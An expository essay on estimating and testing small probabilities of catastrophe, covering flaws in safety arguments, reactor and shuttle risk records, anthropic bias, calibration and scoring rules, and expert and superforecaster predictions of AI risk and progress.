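In their example, the argument looks solid, and readers put the chance of a serious flaw at only 1 in 1,000. They also put the chance of a catastrophe, if there is a flaw, at 1 in 1,000. Multiplying these gives one in a million for the second half of the formula. The first half is only about one in a billion, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed rather than sound.

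A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Such errors can happen despite great care. The designers of Castle Bravo, a 1954 American nuclear test, understood the physics involved and knew that lives were at stake. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7.

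*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes two expert estimates of the chance that laboratory work on influenza would start a global pandemic. The experts used the same simple model, but their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million, so at least one must be badly wrong.

The correction matters only for extreme claims. A flaw that might add one chance in a million makes no practical difference to an estimate of 10%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* notes that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are very far from tiny, so the correction mostly affects reassurances, such as a claim that some model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. Someone with an argument that AI is 99.9% certain to cause human extinction should also allow for a flaw in it, which will lower the figure.

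The hardest quantity to estimate is the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues consider it for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. The chance of disaster given a wrong argument would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had justified a figure that low. A physicist could reply that a mistake in a safety argument doesn't create a danger. An error in a proof that a pencil is safe to drop wouldn't make the pencil more dangerous. Ord and colleagues accept the point about pencils, because there is no plausible way for one to destroy the world, and dropping it is as likely to prevent a disaster as to cause one. They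 would disagree with the physicist about how plausible the black-hole story is, and the formula cannot resolve that.

Some probabilities are too small to be anyone's real degree of belief. In a talk at Oxford, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which reports the remark, objects that the chance of an error in such an estimate is far larger than the estimate itself. As a remedy, Ord and colleagues suggest using several independent arguments. The collider's main safety paper offered more than one. It argued that black holes should evaporate almost at once, and that even if they did not, the long survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars under constant cosmic-ray bombardment shows that any black holes the collider made would grow too slowly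 to threaten the Earth.

A catastrophe is strong evidence that the assessor's argument was flawed, because a flawed argument is a much more likely cause than extraordinary bad luck. It is much weaker evidence that the assessor was careless. Suppose a careful assessor's arguments have a hidden flaw 1 time in 1,000 and a careless one's 1 time in 100, with everything else as in the one-in-a-billion example. A catastrophe would then make it 99.9% certain that the careful assessor's argument had failed, but it would raise the odds of carelessness only tenfold. A reader who had put the chance of carelessness at 10% should now put it at about 53%, which is too low to justify punishing anyone.

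In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melting at a US nuclear plant at 1 in 20,000 per year of operation. By Benjamin and colleagues' count, the world has since had three such accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, roughly four times the predicted rate. Two of them, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, involved inadequate control-room instruments and operator errors that the analysis had not covered. Only the third, Fukushima, came from a kind of danger the study covered, and one accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the prediction. The comparison is rough, since it applies a study of American plants to the whole world. Still, the Reactor Safety Study seems to have estimated the risks it covered fairly well and missed the ones involved in the other two accidents.

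Assessors can add a margin for dangers they cannot name. Drawing mainly on the history of space programs, Benjamin and colleagues find that the risk from unknown or underrated dangers is commonly four or five times the risk from known ones, especially when a technology is new and its developers are in a hurry. Leaving this margin out of an assessment of a new technology is a fault in the process.

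They also tried to separate what NASA could have known from what only the accidents revealed. They took the later shuttle model and removed what engineers had learned from *Challenger* and from *Columbia*, the shuttle lost in 2003. The estimate for the first flight fell from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42. They calculate that by the time of *Challenger*, the true risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have found. If the true figure was 1 in 10, a careful team might have said about 1 in 50. This reconstruction can only be approximate, since they knew how both shuttles were lost, but it suggests that the engineers' 1 in 100 was a reasonable estimate for its time. The managers' figure was 2,000 times lower than the careful team's, an error too large to excuse on the grounds that some dangers were unknown.

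### Events that leave no observers

One flawed safety argument relied on the fact that the Earth still exists. Before an earlier collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, physicists had to consider whether it might turn the planet into an exotic substance called strange matter, or destroy the universe by disturbing empty space. Part of their answer was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years and the Earth, the Moon and the visible stars are still there. Ord and colleagues recount that in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in this reasoning. Even if such collisions destroyed most planets, anyone considering the question would be living on one that had survived.

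*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) sets out the general effect in a simple model. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe strikes a planet, and Q the chance that observers still appear there if it does. By Bayes' rule, the share of observers who find a catastrophe in their planet's past is PQ / (1 − P + PQ). Suppose a catastrophe strikes 500 of 1,000 planets, and observers still appear on one in ten of those 500. Observers will then live on the 500 planets that escaped and on 50 that were struck, so only about 9% of inhabited planets will show traces of an event that struck half of all planets. If observers never appear on a planet that was struck, the share is zero however common the event is.

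In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have prevented humans from existing, such as the largest asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions. Beard and colleagues note that most estimates of extinction risk ignore this effect. If the effect is real, humanity's long survival is a weaker reason for confidence than it appears, though that would not mean the risk is high.

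Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disputes the claim that the missing catastrophes distort estimates from the historical record in the way that survivorship bias would. An example with two possible worlds of 1,000 planets each shows the difficulty with that claim. In the safe world every planet survives, and in the dangerous world half are destroyed without trace. Every observer in either world sees a clean record, but the safe world has 1,000 inhabited planets and the dangerous one only 500. Someone who knows only that they are on one of these 1,500 planets should therefore think it twice as likely that they are in the safe world. An outside observer who watched a single planet survive would reach the same 2 to 1 odds, because survival is certain in the safe world and has a 50% chance in the dangerous one. Counted this way, survival is ordinary evidence of safety and no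 correction is necessary.

The philosopher John Leslie's firing squad story supports the same intuition. A prisoner faces a large squad of expert marksmen, and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but would be foolish to conclude that there was nothing to explain. The marksmen are much more likely to have missed on purpose than by chance.

The dispute is over whether people should treat their own existence as evidence or take it for granted. Those who count it as evidence avoid the bias, but their method favours any theory that implies more observers, even when nothing else supports that theory. Philosophers have not agreed on which problem to accept.

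Sometimes assessors can avoid the problem by using evidence that people could observe whether or not the disaster had happened. People on Earth would be able to see that the Moon or a distant star had turned into strange matter, so the survival of those bodies is evidence about that danger. A disturbance of empty space would also destroy its observers, so Tegmark and Bostrom used the date at which the Earth formed instead. If such events were frequent, most observers would be on planets that formed early enough to produce them before being destroyed, but the Earth formed fairly late. Correcting the flaw in the original argument did not overturn its reassuring conclusion, since they still put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year.

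For AI, the bias could affect only forecasts of events that would kill everyone or nearly everyone. People would survive a lesser catastrophe and record it, so years without one count as evidence in the normal way. The dispute has had little practical effect on extinction forecasts so far, because the technology is new. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of extinction from AI at 1% and another at 0.1%. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, ten years of it would move a reader who began at even odds to only 52% in favour of the lower figure. If survival is not evidence, the reader stays at 50%.

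## How many events it takes to test calibration

If an assessor says "10%" many times, anyone can check those estimates by counting whether about a tenth of the events happened. The series has to be long enough, because a single outcome seldom separates a good estimate of a rare event from a bad one.

Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a standard measure. Sort an assessor's T forecasts by the probability stated. For each probability d, let n(d) be the number of forecasts and a(d) the share of them in which the event happened. Then:

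calibration score = sum over all d of (n(d) / T) × |a(d) − d|

A score of zero means that the frequencies match the forecasts exactly, but chance usually keeps the score above zero even when the stated probabilities are right. If ten events each have a 10% probability, exactly one happens only 39% of the time, and none happens 35% of the time. Statisticians therefore test calibration by calculating the chance of a count at least as extreme as the observed one if the stated probability were right. By convention, they reject the stated probability if that chance is below 5%.

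### When nothing has happened yet

Suppose a company tests a safeguard n times and it never fails. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a claim that the safeguard fails at most once in 1,000 uses, the company needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 4,700 trials in all.

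Casting doubt on the claim takes far fewer trials. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure in the first 51 trials would be less than 5%.

For short records the approximation is too high, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives the exact upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After ten trials without a failure, the bound on the failure rate is 26%. After the space shuttle's 24 safe flights before *Challenger*, it was about 12%, so those flights could not rule out even a failure rate of 1 in 10, NASA's later figure.

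The bound is easy to mistake for an estimate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators advise companies to use the rule of three for some side effects that never appeared in trials but that patients reported once the drug was on sale. This can make a side effect look more common than it is. A trial of 1,500 patients with no cases gives an upper bound of 1 in 500 even if the true rate is one in a million. Likewise, a critic may be right that an AI company's tests do not rule out a 1 in 500 risk, but the tests are not evidence that the risk is that high.

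### Telling 1% from 2%

When some events have happened, the question is usually whether an assessor's figure is off by some factor. Suppose an assessor says 1% each time and a critic suspects that the truth is 2%. The critic wants at most a 5% chance of rejecting the assessor's figure if it is right, and an 80% chance of rejecting it if the truth is 2%. The usual formula for the number of forecasts, with p₀ = 0.01 and p₁ = 0.02, is:

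n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The constants 1.645 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% false-rejection rate and the 80% detection rate. The critic needs about 800 forecasts, which will produce eight events on average if the true probability is 1% and 16 if it is 2%. If the critic rejects the assessor's figure at 13 or more events, they will wrongly reject a true 1% about 6% of the time and catch a true 2% about 81% of the time. These rates aren't exactly 5% and 80% because the number of events must be a whole number.

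| Stated probability | Suspected true frequency | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 70 |
| 1% | 2% | about 800 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 8,000 |
| 1% | 10% | about 30 |

An assessor who makes four such forecasts a year would need 200 years to make 800. Finer distinctions require far more observations. *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, calculates that if the true rate of some bad outcome is 1%, an inspector needs 29,799 observations before the 95% upper bound is expected to fall to 1.1%.

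The last row of the table shows that 30 forecasts can be enough to detect an assessor who says 1% when the true probability is 10%. A fairly short record can therefore reveal that someone is badly overconfident, but it can't confirm that their small probabilities are accurate.

### Forecasts that fail together

These numbers assume that the forecasts are independent, which forecasts on related subjects rarely are. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone in September 2024 predicting political and economic events of 2025, many of which depended on who would win the American presidential election. A forecaster who treated one candidate's victory as certain would have looked brilliant or terrible on many questions at once.

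If every pair of outcomes has the same correlation ρ, then n forecasts carry as much information about the average frequency as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.05, the 800 forecasts carry about as much information as 20 independent ones (800/40.95). For events with a 1% probability, this correlation means that when one event happens, the chance of each of the others rises from 1% to about 6%. With 20 independent forecasts, no events would occur 82% of the time if the true rate were 1%, and 67% of the time if it were 2%, so we could hardly tell the two rates apart.

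Making more forecasts of the same kind does not help, because the formula never rises above 1/ρ, which is 20 here. It helps to spread the forecasts over unrelated subjects or periods instead. If the 800 forecasts fell into 80 unrelated groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.05 only inside each group, they would count as about 550 independent forecasts. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods for this reason. Forecasts of harm from AI may be hard to spread out this way, since many depend on how fast the technology improves.

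### The reactor record

Nuclear power has one of the longest records for testing an estimate of a rare disaster. The last section compared the 1975 Reactor Safety Study's figure of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year with three accidents, but that count is open to dispute. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, count between three and five cases of core damage in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, depending on whether Fukushima, where three reactors melted down, is one accident or three. They report that estimates for individual plants usually lie between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per year.

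The table takes the larger total of 15,000 reactor-years and shows how surprising each count would be.

| Fukushima counted as | Total accidents | Chance of at least that many if the rate is 1 in 20,000 | If the rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accident | 3 | 4% | 19% |
| Three accidents | 5 | 0.1% | 2% |

The bottom row overstates the evidence because the calculation treats the accidents as independent, but one tsunami disabled all three reactors. Counting them as one accident gives a better test of the estimated rate. Three is still the right count for predicting how many reactors will melt, and an analysis that considers one reactor at a time will miss the danger of several failing together. Sornette and colleagues list this omission among the weaknesses of the usual method.

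The result also depends on which reactors are included and when the count stops. Chernobyl's reactor was of a different design from the American ones. Excluding it leaves two accidents, and the chance of at least two at a rate of 1 in 20,000 is about 17%. That chance is somewhat lower if the operating years of other designs are also excluded. Sornette and colleagues wrote the year after Fukushima, and stopping a count just after an accident makes the rate look higher. With 20,000 reactor-years and still only three accidents, the 4% in the table would become 8%.

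The 1975 figure was therefore probably too low for the world's reactors as a whole, but three accidents are too few to show by how much. Three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years are consistent with any rate from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700 per reactor-year at the 95% level. By the rule of three, supporting a rate of 1 in 20,000 would have required 60,000 reactor-years without an accident, or about 150 years with 400 reactors running.

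Sornette and colleagues concede that three to five events are too few for broad conclusions. For more data, they used a list of 99 nuclear incidents from 1952 to 2009 that had killed someone or caused more than $50,000 in damage. Events costing over a billion dollars were about 100 times as frequent as the risk studies of the 1970s implied. The comparison is loose, because the list includes other nuclear facilities as well as power reactors. The rate of incidents also changed over the period, falling by about 70% after Chernobyl.

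Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, object to the estimates for a different reason. In practice a reactor has at most one core-damage accident, so engineers can't observe the frequency of such accidents. They calculate it by multiplying the frequency of dangerous faults by the fraction of time the protective systems are out of action. This is correct only if faults are no more frequent when the protection is down. If a plant has a dangerous fault every ten years on average and its protection is down 1% of the time, the calculation gives one core-damage accident in 1,000 years. But if faults arise at five times the average rate while the protection is down, the true figure is one in 200 years.

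Wortman and colleagues conclude that the bias makes plants look safer than they are and that regulators should stop using the metric. However, they also say that operating records contain too little data to measure the dependence between faults and protection, so the size of the bias is unknown. Sornette and colleagues point out that specialists have long used these calculations mainly to find and discuss weak points, a purpose for which the absolute number matters less. An AI company that uses a similar calculation to find gaps in its safeguards could make the same defence, but not if it also publishes the result as the level of risk.

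### Calibrated but uninformative

Even a long, well-calibrated record may be weak evidence of skill. Dawid imagines a place where it rains every second day. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who always says 0% or 100% and is always right. Checking only the odd-numbered days would show that the first forecaster is poorly calibrated on them. Dawid's strictest version of calibration requires forecasts to match frequencies in every subset of days that someone could pick out using the forecaster's own information. Each subset contains fewer events than the whole record, so this test needs even more data.

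Paleka and colleagues describe a case where calibration favours the worse forecaster. One hundred cardinals are about to elect one of themselves as pope. A lazy forecaster gives each a 1% chance. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% each to five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. On Hart's measure, the lazy forecaster gets a perfect score of zero. The informed one scores about 0.01, because one in five of the front-runners won and the forecast implied one in ten.

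Scoring rules correct this by rating each forecast against its own outcome. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score is −ln(p) if the event happened and −ln(1 − p) if it did not. Lower is better for both. In the papal election, the informed forecaster has a better average Brier score than the lazy one, 0.0085 to 0.0099. The gap is wider under the logarithmic score, 0.032 to 0.056.

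In *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers*, Masnadi-Shirazi (2013) explains how the Brier score divides into calibration and refinement. Refinement measures how well the forecasts sort events into groups that nearly always happen and groups that nearly never do. The informed forecaster loses 0.0005 on calibration and 0.0080 on refinement, while the lazy one loses 0 and 0.0099.

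### What the scores reward

Both scores are "proper", which means forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². For an event with a 10% chance, saying 10% gives an expected 0.09, while saying either 0% or 20% gives 0.10.

The two scores treat small probabilities very differently.

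| Stated probability | Brier, event does not happen | Brier, event happens | Logarithmic, event does not happen | Logarithmic, event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

After a disaster, the Brier score penalizes an assessor who had given it a 1% chance almost as much as one who had called it impossible. The logarithmic score penalizes the second assessor far more, but one confident mistake can ruin an otherwise excellent record.

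Someone who always says no does very well on the Brier score when the event is rare. Suppose 1% of product launches cause serious harm. A forecaster who says 0% every time has an average Brier score of 0.0100, and one who correctly says 1% every time averages 0.0099. Both look excellent, since saying 50% every time would earn 0.25. Each harmless launch puts the always-no forecaster ahead by 0.0001, and each harmful one puts them behind by 0.0199. In a series of 100 launches, the always-no forecaster has a 37% chance of finishing first, because that is the chance that no launch does harm.

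Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who always gives a 0% chance of harm receives an infinite penalty after a single harmful launch. Saying 0.01% instead avoids this, but if 1% of launches are harmful, the penalty will still average about 0.092 in the long run, compared with 0.056 for a forecaster who says 1%. Critics can also compare any forecaster with someone who always quotes the long-run frequency. A forecaster who always says 0% cannot beat that person for long, however good the raw score looks.

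Averaging scores over different kinds of questions can also distort the comparison between forecasters. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set of 50 even bets and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the even bets, and averages 0.125 on the Brier score. Another knows only the 5% chance for the rare events but cuts the average on the even bets from 0.25 to 0.15, and averages about 0.10 overall. The second forecaster gets the better (lower) score, although perfect foresight of rare disasters would usually be worth far more.

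Paleka and colleagues go further and say that no amount of skill at forecasting very rare events can make up for failing to tell 40% chances from 60% chances. This is true only of events with a probability below about 1%. Telling 40% from 60% improves the Brier score on an even bet by just 0.01, whereas perfect foresight improves it by 0.0475 on an event with a 5% chance. The second forecaster in their example is also quite skilled, because reaching 0.15 requires sorting the even bets into chances of about 18% and 82%. On the logarithmic score, the two forecasters nearly tie, at about 0.35 and 0.34.

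Neither score considers how much damage an event does. Taleb (2020), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a trader who expected the market to rise but had bet on a fall. These positions were consistent because the trader thought a fall was unlikely but could be enormous. A good record on yes-or-no questions can thus accompany bad judgment about losses. This gap is widest when the size of the loss follows a power law, in which extreme cases are rare but account for much of the total. If the exponent of the power law is 1.15, a value Taleb uses in one illustration, the average loss among those above a high threshold is nearly eight times the threshold.

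Nuclear accidents are an extreme case. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) found in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* that Fukushima caused nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents in their database. Someone who had correctly forecast the yearly number of accidents until 2010 could still have been badly wrong about the damage.

### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people look for those who predicted it. The press credited economists who had foreseen the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 with superior powers of prediction. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows why this is a bad way to find good forecasters. Suppose that ten of 1,000 launches cause harm, and an alarmist gave a 100% chance of harm every time. Over all 1,000 launches, the alarmist's Brier score is 0.99, close to the worst possible score of 1. On the ten harmful launches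 alone, the alarmist gets a perfect score of 0, while someone who correctly gave a 1% chance each time scores 0.98.

The same thing happens with less absurd forecasts. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases in which the outcome was a number, partly predictable and partly random. The first forecaster knew everything predictable about each case. The second knew only the long-run pattern. The third, whom they call the extremist, knew as much as the first but added 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes to every forecast. Lower scores are better in every column.

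| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, highest 5% of outcomes | Score with weights fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows all that is predictable | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.018 |
| Knows the long-run pattern | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 0.575 |

The extremist, a forecaster who always exaggerates, comes closest on the highest 5% of outcomes, because outcomes get into that group partly through chance pushing them above what the evidence suggested. The effect disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, because chance then plays little part in which cases are extreme. AI catastrophes are unlikely to be that predictable.

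A critic who cares most about disasters can still give them extra weight, provided the critic fixes the weights before the outcomes are known and applies them to every case. The last column of the table uses a score of this type:

score = ∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz

Here F(z) is the stated probability that the outcome will be at most z, and 1[y ≤ z] equals 1 if the actual outcome y was at most z and 0 otherwise. The score is a sum of Brier scores, one for each possible threshold z, and w(z) sets how much each threshold counts. In the table, w(z) is 1 above the level that only 5% of outcomes exceed, and 0 below it. The score now penalizes the extremist on every quiet day for having said that a disaster was likely.

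With yes-or-no questions, a critic can fairly decide beforehand to count forecasts about deaths ten times as much as forecasts about service failures, whether or not anyone dies. The critic can also select cases by what the forecaster said, for example by checking every forecast of a 30% chance or more, but selecting them by what happened is unfair.

Weighting removes the reward for exaggeration but does not add information. The first two forecasters have almost the same score in the last column, though one knows much more than the other. In further simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that statistical tests using weighted scores were generally no better at identifying the superior forecaster than tests using ordinary scores.

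### Passing the test without knowledge

A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be sure of passing a calibration test in the long run, whatever the weather does. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved this in the 1990s, and Hart recalls that several journals rejected their paper because the result "cannot be true".

The trick requires random choice. If the forecaster used a fixed method, an opponent who controlled the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. The forecaster avoids this by sometimes choosing at random between two probabilities. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) gives the example of announcing 70% with probability one-third and 50% with probability two-thirds.

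Hart's proof treats forecasting as a game against this opponent. A forecaster who knew the opponent's strategy could easily be calibrated by announcing the actual chance of rain each day, rounded to a convenient figure. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games with finitely many moves, then implies that a single randomised strategy works against every opponent. Hart shows that N³ forecasts are enough to bring the expected calibration score down to 1/N, so 1,000 forecasts are enough for a score of 0.1 and a million for 0.01. The strategy is hardly worth using for rare events, because an ignorant assessor can do as well by quoting the long-run frequency.

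Other tests have the same weakness. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, explain that an ignorant expert can pass any test that reliably passes experts who know the true probabilities, if the test uses only the forecasts made and the outcomes that followed. They construct a test that an ignorant expert cannot be sure of passing, but it requires the expert to state in advance what they would predict after every possible history. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) finds that when the data are finite, an ignorant expert can still manipulate tests that use only forecasts and outcomes, even if everyone knows that the order of the events carries no information.

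Contracts can do a little better. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) distinguishes experts from charlatans by their ability to find things out. The client pays a fee, and the adviser names the outcome they think least likely and pays a penalty if it happens. Suppose there are two possible outcomes, the fee is $450 and the penalty is $1,000. A charlatan who thinks the outcomes equally likely expects to lose $50 and declines. An expert with the same initial belief can run a $50 study that cuts the chance of paying the penalty from 1/2 to 3/8, and so expects to gain $25. But Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can turn away every charlatan. In this example, a charlatan who wrongly believes that one outcome has only a 25% chance expects to gain $200 and signs.

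## Judging forecasters by the questions that do resolve

Nobody will ever score a forecast of human extinction, but the people who make such forecasts also predict things that resolve within a few years. A critic can score those predictions and give more weight to the extinction estimates of whoever did best. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose a version of this approach that relies partly on early signs of long-run dangers. They admit that it's often doubtful whether the questions that resolve quickly are relevant, and that the relevant ones may take decades to resolve.

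The method assumes that people who are accurate about the next few years are also more accurate about distant and unprecedented events. They might be, if their accuracy comes from general habits such as weighing evidence carefully. But an excellent record on elections would be no reason to believe a forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year, an example from Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

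Even if the skill does carry over, short-run questions can help decide between the rival camps only if the camps answered them differently. If people expect the same results in 2030 whether or not they fear extinction, the likelihood ratio of those results is one, so the results favor neither camp.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a test of such forecasts with 169 people from June to October 2022. About half were superforecasters, people with top records in earlier tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within two years. The rest were experts on dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI.

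Participants worked in teams and could win money for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that improved others' forecasts. Questions about the years after 2030 would resolve too late for ordinary scoring, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

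| Harm caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' figure for extinction from AI by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction from any cause, the experts' median was 6% and the superforecasters' was 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

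Participants were paid to argue for months, but the gap between them hardly narrowed. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially when they didn't expect a score that could embarrass them. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run, and overestimated how worried others were about it. An unbiased forecaster who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it surpasses humans would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

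Neither group was a random sample. According to comments on the institute's announcement, 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about human extinction from AI is common. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

### The first 38 answers

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the scores. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

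| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. A critic who looked only at the AI questions would have preferred the experts, even though the superforecasters did better on these climate questions and the two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions.

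Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change or to extend the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, and that such questions favor a forecaster who always predicts no change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend.

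Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-run risk. The most accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried than the others, so even a critic who trusts short-run accuracy as a guide can't use it here to choose between those views. The result doesn't show whether short-run accuracy predicts long-run accuracy, which nobody can measure yet. A score based on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, and noise pushes any correlation toward zero.

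The olympiad result favours the experts. They had given it 3.7 times the superforecasters' probability, so a reader who started at even odds between the two groups' views of AI progress should now put about 79% on the experts'. But most of the disagreement about extinction was not about the pace of AI. After the tournament, the organisers asked some participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%, so the experts' figure went from nine times the superforecasters' to six times. Only about 20 experts answered, and the wording differed slightly from the tournament's. Even so, a superforecaster who now accepts that AI is advancing quickly could consistently still think extinction unlikely.

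Morris, writing with the organisers, concedes that the two groups had agreed on many short-run questions, so the answers could not favour either. Forecasting Research Institute staff have since brought together 22 people to look for better questions. Some of them put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the others put it at 0.12%. The participants searched together for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most.

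The groups do disagree on one tournament question due in 2030. It asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The odds will move ninefold toward the experts if he affirms it, but only by a factor of 1.09 toward the superforecasters if he doesn't.

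### Newer forecasts of AI progress

In a later set of scored forecasts, 421 people predicted how AI would develop during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. Most of these people were far more worried about AI than the superforecasters were. Three-quarters gave over a 10% chance that AI able to do every job better and more cheaply than people would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction.

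| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human experts' baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

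The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high". OpenAI did raise it, so the forecasters erred in both directions. As before, people who expected the all-capable AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

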